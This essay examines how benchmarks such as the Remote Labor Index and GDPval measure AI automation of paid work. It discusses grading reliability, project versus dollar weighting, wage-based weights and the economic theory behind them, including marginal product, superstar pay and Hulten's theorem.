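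Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but this is weak evidence that they can tell good work from bad, because they rejected nearly everything. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%, of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as machines produce more complex work. The graders also knew which version was the professional's, and they spent 11.4 minutes on average on each judgement, while GDPval's blind comparisons took more than an hour.

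Human-level performance would produce an automation rate below 100%. Suppose a second freelancer, just as good as the first, did all 240 projects, and graders considered the two versions equally good 30% of the time. The second freelancer would win 35% of the comparisons and tie 30%, for an automation rate of 65%. The real figure might be lower, because freelancers sometimes fail and the researchers kept only work that had completed the project successfully.

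### From six projects to 99

In the first results, the best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects, one more than Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Most of the successes, such as sound effects for a retro video game, were in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval.

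| Results published | Best system | Projects passed | Automation rate | Best OpenAI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | GPT-5, 1.7% |
| By early July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | GPT-5.2, 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

Early reports of Fable 5's result, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, gave 16.1% instead of 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers had graded only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and 35 passes out of 218 would be 16.1%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240, so the testers probably graded the other 22 projects after the government lifted the restrictions.

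According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), the November scores come from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra failed almost four in five projects.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better use of the models rather than better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, testers originally let each agent spend up to $30 on a project, but by July they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved the results. A fair comparison with people should probably include it, since freelancers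 check their own work.

A pass also doesn't always save much money. Fable 5's limit of $150 is three-quarters of the price of the median project. The index measures savings separately with *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the total cost of the projects if the buyer always uses the cheapest method that works. If a machine does a $200 project for $150 but fails at a $600 one, the total falls from $800 to $750, or by 6.25%. Unlike GDPval's cost formula, autoflation leaves out the expense of reviewing the machine's work, and it ignores money spent on failed attempts.

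### Automated grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge was an agent that opened and inspected both versions of the work, then decided whether a client would accept the machine's. The researchers set its passing threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human graders' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

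| Model | Passed by people | Passed by AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.33%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) | 2.3 times |

If the human graders were right, at least 28 of the 43 passes the judge gave GPT-5.5 were mistakes. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the graders did, so it was useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they could do.

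The researchers think the judge failed because grading requires the same skills as the work. In an architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and malformed. A grader would have to open the model in the right program to see the problem. AI agents were still weak at operating such programs, whether designing or grading. The threshold worked on earlier models, perhaps because their bad work also looked bad.

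### Near parity and near zero

In September 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat human experts on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 was close to parity with them. But a month later, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and no agent passed more than 2.5%. Both tests used real professionals' work and counted ties in the AI's favour.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval covers salaried occupations that mostly produce documents, and Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as work such as writing, web search and administration. The index includes much more design, video, audio and architecture. Its exclusions also probably lower AI scores, since they include back-end programming, which is all text and code and so suits language models unusually well.

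The type of file affects how easily a model can check its work. A model can reread a report it has written, but to check an animation it has to watch the result and notice, for example, that a character's arm passes through a tree. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development.

The choice of work probably can't explain the whole gap, though. If GPT-5 had passed 38.8% of the index's office-style projects and failed all the others, its four successes would imply that only about ten of the 240 projects were office-style. The index probably has more than that, since it includes data analysis, web applications and report writing.

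The instructions also differ, though perhaps less than they seem to. Freelancers supplied the original briefs and files, and the researchers asked for anything missing, so agents had enough information to do the work. But a complete brief can still leave many choices to the worker. The tree-care company, for example, supplied a script and a voice but left the animator to invent every picture. GDPval's requests often specify more of these choices, and GPT-5 did worse when they didn't.

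The index also has a stricter standard of acceptance. A GDPval grader can prefer the machine's report even when both reports are flawed, whereas the index requires the machine's work to match a successful professional's and be acceptable to a client. One missing file can cause a rejection even if the rest is excellent. Project length seems to matter less. The projects take people more than twice as long as those in earlier benchmarks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall on longer projects.

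The index result bears more closely on OpenAI's charter than the GDPval result does, mainly because the charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous". In the index, an agent has to turn a brief into something a client would buy, and nobody repairs its work afterwards. GPT-5 could have received its GDPval score even if a professional had to redo most of the tasks. But GDPval is a better sample of "economically valuable work". Nurses, accountants and managers earn far more in total than animators and ring designers, so a system could fail at every project in the index and still outperform people at most paid work. An automation rate of 41% therefore doesn't mean that machines can do 41% of the economy's work, or even 41% of remote work.

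The same model still gets very different scores on different suites of professional work. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, which is almost three times the model's automation rate on the index. Kan and colleagues group Agents' Last Exam with GDPval as suites whose fields were chosen by share of GDP or from O*NET.

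An employer can also test machines on its own work, which avoids the need to find self-contained projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools as employees do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% on a rubric that gives credit for partly finished work, so a report with that score may still be one that no manager would accept. A later test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. On the index, an unacceptable report would score zero. That is harsh if the report needs only ten minutes of correction, but it fits the idea of autonomous work better.

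### Counting projects or dollars

The automation rate weights every project equally, at 1/240. The index also reports dollars earned, the total price of the projects a system completes, which weights each project by its share of the $143,991 total. The two methods ranked some of the first systems differently.

| System | Projects passed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
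| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned $322 less. Each system's share of the dollars was less than half its share of the projects. These lower shares don't prove that the systems were worse at expensive work. Half of the projects cost $200 or less and only a few cost more than $10,000, so even six projects picked at random would usually include none of the most expensive ones.

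A small invented suite shows how far the two scores can diverge. It has nine logo designs at $200 each and one architectural project at $10,000, for a total of $11,800. System A completes all the logos but fails the architectural project. System B completes only the architectural project.

| | Projects completed | Score by projects | Dollars earned | Score by dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 of 10 | 90% | $1,800 | 15% |
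| System B | 1 of 10 | 10% | $10,000 | 85% |

B looks much better by dollars, since A can do less than a sixth of the work by price. But B would give most clients nothing usable, so A looks much better by projects. Counting projects makes more sense for finding out how often a client will get an acceptable result. The charter's phrase "economically valuable work" seems closer to counting dollars, at least if price is a fair measure of value.

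Scoring by dollars also keeps the score from depending on how the work is split into tasks. If the architecture client had bought 50 separate drawings at $200 each, the suite would have 59 projects instead of ten. A's score by projects would fall from 90% to 15%, although the work would be the same. The architecture would still account for 85% of the dollars.

The disadvantage is that the score can depend on very few judgements. In the real index, a $10,000 project counts as much towards the score by dollars as 50 projects at the median price. An agent that completed only this project would have earned almost six times as much as Manus did in the first results. If graders wrongly accepted its work, the automation rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, but the score by dollars would rise by 6.9 points.

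## How the choice of weights changes the score

Although OpenAI used wages to choose GDPval's 44 occupations, each occupation counts for 1/44 of the headline score, or 2.3%. Weighting by wages would raise the share for general and operations managers to 15.9% and cut the share for concierges to 0.06%.

### From 84% to 47%

Suppose an AI system beats experts in every GDPval occupation except the seven with the largest wage bills. The wage figures come from the table that Patwardhan and colleagues published.

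| Occupation | Wage bill (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477.16 | 15.9% |
| Registered nurses | $323.05 | 10.8% |
| Software developers | $239.18 | 8.0% |
| Financial managers | $147.74 | 4.9% |
| Lawyers | $136.66 | 4.6% |
| Accountants and auditors | $135.44 | 4.5% |
| Customer service representatives | $123.70 | 4.1% |
| **These seven** | **$1,582.93** | **52.9%** |
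| **The other 37** | **$1,408.75** | **47.1%** |
| **All 44** | **$2,991.68** | **100%** |

With equal weights, the system passes 37 of 44 occupations, or 84%. With wage weights, it scores 47%, because those 37 occupations account for $1,408.75 billion of the $2,991.68 billion in total wages. The claim that it outperforms experts at most of this work is true by the first calculation and false by the second. A system that beat experts in only the seven largest occupations would get the opposite result, scoring 16% with equal weights and 53% with wage weights.

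A single occupation can change whether a system outperforms experts at "most" of the work. If the original system also beat customer service representatives, its wage-weighted score would rise to 51%, which would again count as "most". Its equally weighted score would rise only from 84% to 86%.

The example is extreme because the system fails in exactly the occupations that pay the most in total. The gap between the two scores is:

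wage-weighted score − equally weighted score = Σ (wᵢ − 1/44) pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the wage weight of occupation i and pᵢ is the system's performance in it. If performance is uncorrelated with the wage bill, the positive and negative terms cancel and the weights make no difference. The two scores differ most when a system fails in all 13 occupations with above-average wage bills and succeeds in the other 31. It then scores 70% with equal weights and 27% with wage weights, a gap of 44 percentage points.

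Real models' win rates also differ between occupations by less than 100 points. If a model's win rate were 40% in those 13 occupations and 60% in the rest, the gap would be a fifth as large, about 9 points. The model would score 54% with equal weights and 45% with wage weights, so the choice could still matter for a threshold of 50%.

### What each set of weights measures

If every occupation has equal weight, the score is the share of listed occupations in which a system succeeds. This is useful for judging how varied the system's abilities are, because no large occupation can dominate the score. But occupations that make up very little of the economy, such as film editor and private detective, count as much as the largest ones.

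Employment weighting measures the share of workers whose jobs the system can do. It is the natural choice for estimating how many people a system might affect, and it gives more weight to large, low-paid occupations than wage weighting does. For example, customer service representatives and lawyers have similar total wages, $124 billion and $137 billion. If the average representative earns $45,000 and the average lawyer $180,000, there are about 2.7 million representatives and 760,000 lawyers. Employment weighting would then give customer service 3.6 times the weight of law, whereas wage weighting gives law slightly more.

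Wage weighting measures the share of employers' pay that goes to work the system can do. With the same pay figures, one lawyer counts as much as four customer service representatives, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the lawyer's work is worth four times as much.

Weighting by value added measures the share of economic output instead. This is harder because governments publish value added by industry, not by occupation. One method is to give each of GDPval's nine sectors its share of GDP, then divide that share among the sector's chosen occupations in proportion to their wages.

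| Occupation | Equal weights | Wage weights | Value-added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.8% |
| Registered nurses | 2.3% | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| Lawyers | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Property managers | 2.3% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Concierges | 2.3% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

With these weights, property managers now count for more than general managers, whose wage bill is 19 times as large, because the method credits people who look after buildings with the rent those buildings earn. The system that fails in the seven largest occupations scores 74%, so the claim of "most" is true again.

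These weights all describe the economy in some way. A benchmark designer might instead choose weights to influence what developers work on, which is the problem that Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyse. In their model, the designer publishes the weights and an AI lab then decides how much to spend on improving each skill. For a single task, the best weight is:

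v = w × x / (x + rs)

Here w is the task's value to society, x is how easily the lab can improve at it, s is the amount of noise in the results, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If w, x and r all equal 1, the weight is 0.8 when s is 0.25 and 0.5 when s is 1. A noisy task gets less weight because a cautious lab is less willing to invest when the effort may not show up in its score.

This is a reasonable way to steer research, but it could distort a measure of how much work machines can do. A manager's decisions are hard to grade consistently, so the formula would reduce the weight of management even though its share of the economy would not change. Haupt and colleagues also estimated a task's value to society from a survey rather than from pay. In the survey, 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep.

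### Work that the benchmarks leave out

Changing the weights helps only if the test includes the work in question. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares US employment with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks. Many tasks within a benchmark are similar, so the researchers sampled 10,288 of them. GPT-5 then matched each one to O\*NET's families of occupations and to general work activities, such as getting information. A task could match more than one of each. Human annotators checked 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

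The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the matched benchmark examples and law for 0.3%. Physical work can't explain these low shares, since Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. General and operations managers alone earn about 4.4% of all US pay, more than three times the entire management field's share of the examples.

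Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers have favoured work for which instructions are easy to write and answers are easy for a computer to check. Programming fits this description well. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs, but it is harder to specify and check, and the benchmarks contain very little of it.

The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the occupational fields. GDPval alone covers 47.8%, tied for the highest of any single benchmark. But a field counts as covered if it has even one matching task, so these figures are a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has tested each field.

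A tester could try to fix the imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented fields. Lawyers earn about 1.25% of all US wages, roughly four times law's share of the examples, so each legal example could count four times. This would work if the 60 or so legal examples were typical of legal work. If designers chose them because they were easy to specify and check, counting them four times would only make the score depend more on that kind of legal work. Reweighting also can't account for a field with no tasks, because there is no score to weight.

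The same problem can arise within an occupation. Frontier AI models score 0.88 on the 114 economics questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), but those questions cover only two of the ten relevant work activities for economists. If those two activities make up a fifth of an economist's work, the score for the whole job could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98, depending on how the models do on the other eight. Giving economists more weight would not narrow this range.

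The range is almost as wide across the whole economy. The 37 occupations in which the example system beats experts earn about 13% of all US wages, and the seven in which it fails earn about 14.5%. GDPval doesn't test the occupations that earn the other 72.5%. The system could therefore outperform people at anywhere from 13% to 85% of paid work, measured by wages. Changing the weights of the 44 tested occupations can't narrow that range.

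Only new tasks can cover the work that existing benchmarks leave untested. Brand and Burnham describe one attempt, APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law and is not among the 43 benchmarks in the study. In February 2026, the best model scored 30% on it, compared with a 74% rate of wins or ties on GDPval. This difference shows why a tester shouldn't assume that a score will carry over to untested work. It doesn't show that law and finance are harder than other work, because the two tests use different grading methods and the designers of APEX-Agents deliberately made its tasks hard for models.

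### Fewer tasks, larger errors

Even when a test covers the right work, concentrated weights make its score less precise. With equal weights, each of GDPval's 220 public tasks can move the score by at most 0.45 percentage points. With wage weights, one general manager's task can move it by 3.2 points, and one concierge's task by about 0.01 points.

Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise average:

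effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The formula applies when results vary about equally within each occupation. For GDPval's wage bills in billions of dollars, it gives 2,991.68² / 556,659, or about 16.1. The 44 occupations are then only as informative as about 16 equally weighted ones, and the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(44/16.1), or 1.65, times as large as with equal weights. General managers account for 41% of the sampling variance.

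This loss of effective sample size is large by the standards of other AI evaluations. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) applies the same formula to weighted comparisons of language models and treats an effective sample below half the actual one as a warning sign. Only five of its 120 comparisons fell below that level. With wage weights, GDPval's effective sample would be 37% of its actual one.

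The loss of precision could affect whether a score clearly shows that a model outperforms professionals at most tasks. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won on 60% of GDPval's tasks, not counting ties. If this result comes from the 220 public tasks, and each task counts as a single success or failure, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the win rate is clearly above half. If the wage-weighted win rate were also 60%, its margin would be about 10.7 points, and the range from 49% to 71% would include half.

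A tester can recover the lost precision by writing more tasks for the occupations with the largest weights. If 220 GDPval tasks were divided in proportion to the occupations' wage bills, general managers would get 35 of them, nurses would get 24, and concierges would get less than one. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, uses a version of this method. It runs a small pilot test in each category, then spends more of the remaining budget on categories with large weights, variable results or low testing costs.

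That would be the best use of 220 tasks for anyone who had settled on wage weights, but it would make the results much less useful to anyone who preferred other weights. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a similar choice between pooling all the results for one fixed mixture of tasks and keeping a separate, reliable result for each category, so that other people can check and reweight them. GDPval's equal allocation is closer to the second option, but five tasks per occupation are too few to make each occupation's result reliable. For a model that wins half the time, the margin of error in a single occupation is about 44 points with five tasks, and still 18 points with the 30 in the full set.

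## What a wage measures

If a lawyer earns four times as much as a customer service representative, wage weighting gives the lawyer four times the weight. As a description of what employers spend, this is simple arithmetic. As a description of capability, it implies that a machine able to do the lawyer's job has achieved four times as much as one able to do a representative's job, and that needs an argument. The most natural one has three premises:

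1. Work that demands more skill adds more to output.
2. Pay equals what the work adds to output.
3. What demands skill from people is difficult for machines.

If all three hold, better-paid work is generally harder for machines, and a wage-weighted score measures capability as well as spending.

Wages show how hard work is for a machine only if pay tracks output, output tracks skill, and skill tracks difficulty for machines. If a licensing rule doubles pay in a trade, each worker's weight doubles although the work is the same. If some work adds a lot to output but takes little skill, a machine could get a large weight for doing something easy. A task can also require skill from people without being difficult for machines, as with long division, which takes children years to master and which a pocket calculator does instantly.

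Pay is hard to equate with output because pay for the same work differs between countries. Some tasks that nearly everyone finds easy are very hard for machines. The link between skill and output is doubtful even in an ideally competitive labour market.

### Marginal product

A worker's *marginal product* is the extra output an employer gets from one more worker when everything else stays the same. For example, a bakery with one oven might earn $4 on each loaf after paying for ingredients.

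| Bakers | Loaves a day | Loaves the last baker adds | Value added by the last baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $400 |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | $320 |
| 3 | 230 | 50 | $200 |
| 4 | 250 | 20 | $80 |

Each extra baker adds less because the bakers share the oven. If a baker costs $200 a day, the owner hires three, since the third just covers the wage and a fourth would lose the bakery $120 a day. All three earn $200 because they are interchangeable and the owner could let any of them go. Together they bring in $920 a day, or about $307 each. So even in the textbook case, pay matches what the last worker adds, which can be well below the average per worker.

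The table doesn't measure how skilled the bakers are. If two of them left town and the owner couldn't replace them, the remaining baker would be worth up to $400 a day for the same work. A second oven or a higher price for bread would also raise the marginal product. Better bakers would presumably bake more loaves in the same bakery, so the premise about skill is partly right. But a wage-weighted score compares bakers with lawyers and nurses, whose equipment, customers and numbers all differ.

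### Scarcity and danger

Adam Smith noticed the same problem with the prices of goods. Tsang's *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond “Paradox”* quotes his remark in *The Wealth of Nations*: "Nothing is more useful than water: but it will purchase scarce any thing". A diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Economists later explained this by looking at the value of one more unit instead of the total. The first litre of water each day keeps a person alive and the five-hundredth goes on the lawn, but every litre sells for what the last one is worth to the buyer.

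Abilities that nearly everyone has earn no wage premium, even when a job depends on them. Every applicant for a receptionist's job can follow a conversation, so employers don't have to pay extra for it. These shared abilities, which Prunty and colleagues found missing from occupational skill ratings, may make up a large part of human intelligence. Wage weighting counts them to some extent, because low-paid occupations employ many people. But each hour of such work gets a small weight because so many people can do it, however much intelligence it takes.

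A defender could reply that skills are often scarce because they are hard to learn. For surgery, scarcity is decent evidence of difficulty. It is weaker evidence when someone grew up speaking both Finnish and Swahili. An agency may pay well for that combination, although millions of people learn each language as children.

Pay can also compensate for features of the job. Smith listed five circumstances that raise or lower pay: how agreeable the work is, how costly it is to learn, how steady it is, how much trust it involves and how likely a person is to succeed at it. Only the cost of learning is directly about skill. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) sets out the modern version of the theory. In a competitive market, workers can't do better by changing employers, so a job with an undesirable feature has to pay more than an otherwise equal job without it.

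Suppose a welder earns $60,000 on shore and an equally skilled one earns $80,000 on an oil platform. Weighting jobs by pay gives the platform job a third more weight per worker, though the welding is the same. Pay can still equal marginal product, because at $80,000 the employer hires fewer welders and saves them for repairs worth at least that much. So a worker can contribute more without being more skilled.

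This may be less of a problem in practice than in theory, because economists have had trouble finding the extra pay. Ferreira, Martínez-de-Morentin and Erro-Garcés (2024), in *Measuring Job Risks When Hedonic Wage Models Do Not Do the Job*, found little evidence that European workers in riskier or more unpleasant jobs earn more. Those workers were less satisfied with their jobs, which suggests that their wages didn't make up for the conditions. But estimates of the extra pay are hard to trust, whether or not they show any. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, explains that early studies confused the effect of a job's conditions on pay with unmeasured differences between workers. Studies that followed the same people over time reduced that bias but revealed others.

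Jobs with good pay often have good conditions too. Mas cites American figures from 2014 showing that benefits made up more than twice as large a share of compensation at the 80th percentile of wages as at the 20th. Most wage weights are based on a survey that leaves out benefits, so it understates the gap in compensation between the two groups. If benefits are 10% of compensation in a job with a $36,000 wage and 30% in a job with a $140,000 wage, total compensation is $40,000 in the first and $200,000 in the second. The second job then costs the employer five times as much, although its wage is only 3.9 times as high.

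### Small differences in very large markets

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed an explanation for why a few "superstars" earn so much. When technology lets one performer serve a whole country, most customers can choose the best, and someone only slightly worse loses much of the market. A small difference in talent can therefore produce a huge difference in pay.

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), applied this idea to chief executives. In their model, a better executive raises the value of a firm by a certain percentage, so the gain in dollars depends on the size of the firm:

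gain = value of the firm × percentage effect of the difference in talent

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%. That is $160,000 for a firm worth $1 billion, but $16 million for one worth $100 billion. The largest firms therefore outbid the others for the best executives, and the top executive earns more than six times as much as number 250. If a benchmark treated each executive's job as a separate task and weighted it by pay, the top executive's job would count more than six times as much as number 250's, even though the two are almost equally good by this estimate.

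Executives' pay can also change because firms grow or shrink, without any change in the executives' ability. In the model's baseline version, the sixfold rise in the value of large American companies between 1980 and 2003 explains all of the sixfold rise in chief executives' pay. The relationship continued after the original study period. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. Changes in executives' talent are unlikely to explain such a quick fall and recovery.

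Some economists think that chief executives earn so much because weak boards let them overpay themselves. Gabaix and Landier doubt that this explains the long rise in pay, since taken literally it would mean that the average chief executive steals about 80% of their pay. But if weak boards are the explanation, executives are paid more than they add to output, and the argument for wage weighting still fails, because its premise about pay is false rather than its premise about skill.

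A cleaner test comes from early American television. The first stations mostly filmed live, near their own antennas, so a new station gave entertainers in its area a much larger audience than the few hundred people who could fit in a theatre. Stations opened at different times in different places, which allowed Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, to compare areas that had a station with areas still waiting for one.

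After a television station launched locally, the share of entertainers whose pay reached the top 1% of American wages doubled. Middling performers lost out, and total employment of entertainers fell by about 13%. None of this happened in places where regulators had unexpectedly blocked a planned station. The effect also disappeared after 1956, when the videotape recorder made local filming unnecessary. Since local talent is unlikely to have changed each time a station launched, audience size explains the change in pay much better.

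### Output that nobody produces alone

The bakery example assumes that the owner can tell how many loaves each baker adds. In a lot of work, it's impossible to tell how much each worker adds. Autor (2026) notes in his lecture slides, *Superstars & Mediocrities*, that when a worker's output can't be separated from the job, equipment or customer, wages aren't necessarily proportional to skill. Teamwork raises a similar difficulty.

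Suppose a surgeon and an anaesthetist together perform operations worth $10,000 a day after other costs. If either stays at home, there are no operations, so each has a marginal product of $10,000. The clinic can't pay both of them that much, because it would spend $20,000 to earn $10,000. Something other than marginal product, such as bargaining, has to determine how the money is split.

In a city with many clinics, competition can determine how the money is split, but the result has little to do with skill. With 100 surgeons and 90 anaesthetists, one more anaesthetist makes another $10,000 of operations possible, while one more surgeon adds nothing. Clinics will compete for anaesthetists and pay them most of the money. If 20 more anaesthetists qualify, surgeons become the scarce ones and get most of the money instead. A wage-weighted test would then give much more weight to surgery and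 much less to anaesthesia, though both jobs are as hard as before.

### Hulten's theorem

The best defence of wage weights gives up the claim about capability. It uses the weights to estimate how much total output would rise if a task took slightly less labour, and for that purpose they have a solid mathematical basis in a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as:

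d log TFP = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

TFP, or total factor productivity, is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales as a share of GDP. If the improvement is in one kind of labour, the right share is the wage bill for that labour divided by GDP. For a small gain in a single task, the theorem therefore becomes:

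percentage rise in output ≈ (cost of the task's labour / GDP) × percentage gain in its productivity

In the invented economy used earlier to test the word "most", accountants earn a total of $900 an hour, which is 11.25% of the hourly GDP of $8,000. If they become 2% more productive, output rises by 11.25% × 2%, or 0.225%, which is $18 an hour. The same accounting work now takes about $18 less labour an hour, and if pay equals marginal product, that labour can produce about $18 of something else.

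Carers in that economy also have a wage bill of $900, so making them 2% more productive is worth $18 too. The gains are equal even though an accountant earns $60 an hour and a carer $20, and they don't depend on which job is harder. Wage weights divide each wage bill by total wages instead of GDP, which raises each occupation's share from 11.25% to 18% but doesn't change the ranking of tasks.

This defence works without the premises about skill and machines, but it still requires pay to equal marginal product, because the theorem assumes an efficient economy. If a licensing rule keeps accountants' pay artificially high, $18 of their time may produce less than $18 worth of output elsewhere.

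*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving per task. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of GDP and cut their cost by 20%, output would rise by about 1%. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important effects, such as faster scientific research, which could raise the growth rate year after year.

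### Large changes and bottlenecks

The theorem gives only a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. The table shows what happens when a task that accounts for 10% of costs becomes more productive, assuming that labour is the only cost and can move freely between tasks.

| Productivity of the task | Rise in output by the simple formula | If the task's cost share stays at 10% | If tasks must stay in fixed proportions |
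|---|---|---|---|
| 2% higher | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.75 times as high | 17.5% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| 100 times as high | 990% | 58.5% | 11.0% |

How the tasks fit together can be ignored for a 2% gain, but it matters more than anything else for a hundredfold gain. If customers buy so much more of the cheaper task that its share of costs stays constant, the theorem is exact in its logarithmic form, and a hundredfold gain raises output by 58.5%. If every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions, output can't rise by more than 11.1% even when the task is free, because the other 90% of the work takes as much labour as before.

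*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used a version of the theorem with an average productivity gain of 175% per task, shown in the middle row of the table. The paper acknowledges that its estimate holds the economy's mix of tasks fixed, and that gains could be larger if AI leads to new kinds of innovation. They could be much smaller if the affected tasks depend heavily on others that AI doesn't improve.

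When a task limits everything else, its cost is a poor guide to how much it matters if it fails or improves a lot. Baqaee and Farhi argue that a large loss of productivity would do more damage in electricity generation than at Walmart, because most businesses can't operate without power, while shoppers can go to another store. Hulten's theorem implies that the damage would be equal, since each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP.

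They also tested the approximation on the oil shocks of the 1970s. The first-order formula gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, while a second-order version gives 0.61%. The second estimate is larger because oil's share of spending rose as oil became scarce, and the second-order version in effect uses the average of the share before and after the shock. For example, if a sector's share rises from 2% to 6% when its productivity falls by 10%, the original share gives a loss of 0.2% and the average share gives 0.4%.

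Bottlenecks also occur within a single job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. Better AI lowers the cost of the steps it does, but the steps that people still do by hand are a fixed cost, like the expert's review in GDPval's cost formula. To save much more, the firm has to reorganise the work so that AI does some of those steps too.

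### Importance and capability

Tasks can be weighted by their economic importance or by the capability they require, and claims about general AI often need one or the other. If a developer claims that slightly better bookkeeping software would raise national output by a certain amount, bookkeeping should be weighted by its share of costs. The claim that a system can do work accounting for more than half of all wages needs wage weights by definition. Both claims can be assessed without deciding whether bookkeeping takes intelligence.

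Testing whether a system is as capable as a person across the full range of human abilities requires weights other than wages. A tester would have to list the abilities, including those too common to earn a premium, and decide how much each one matters. Wages could replace those judgments only if all three premises of the capability argument were roughly true.

Forecasting what happens to the economy once machines can do most paid work requires a model of how tasks depend on one another. A fixed set of weights of either kind isn't enough, because the table's fixed-proportions and constant-share columns differ so much for large gains.

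Some defenders of OpenAI's charter say that its definition marks a point of large economic consequences. They can use wage weights without claiming that pay measures intelligence, and Hulten's theorem supports those weights for small improvements. But the definition describes a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and the theorem is not a reliable guide to an improvement that large.

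## The same work at different pay: institutions and countries

The capability argument for wage weights and the argument from Hulten's theorem both assume that pay equals what work adds to output. One way to test this is to look for people who do the same work for different pay. Such cases are common, but not all of them are evidence against the assumption, because the same work can add more to output in one place than in another.

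### Licences, unions and bargaining power

American states differ in which occupations need a licence. Dental assistants need one in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared workers in the same occupation across states with more and less licensing, adjusting for general differences between states and between occupations. They estimated that licensing all workers in an occupation rather than none raised average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%.

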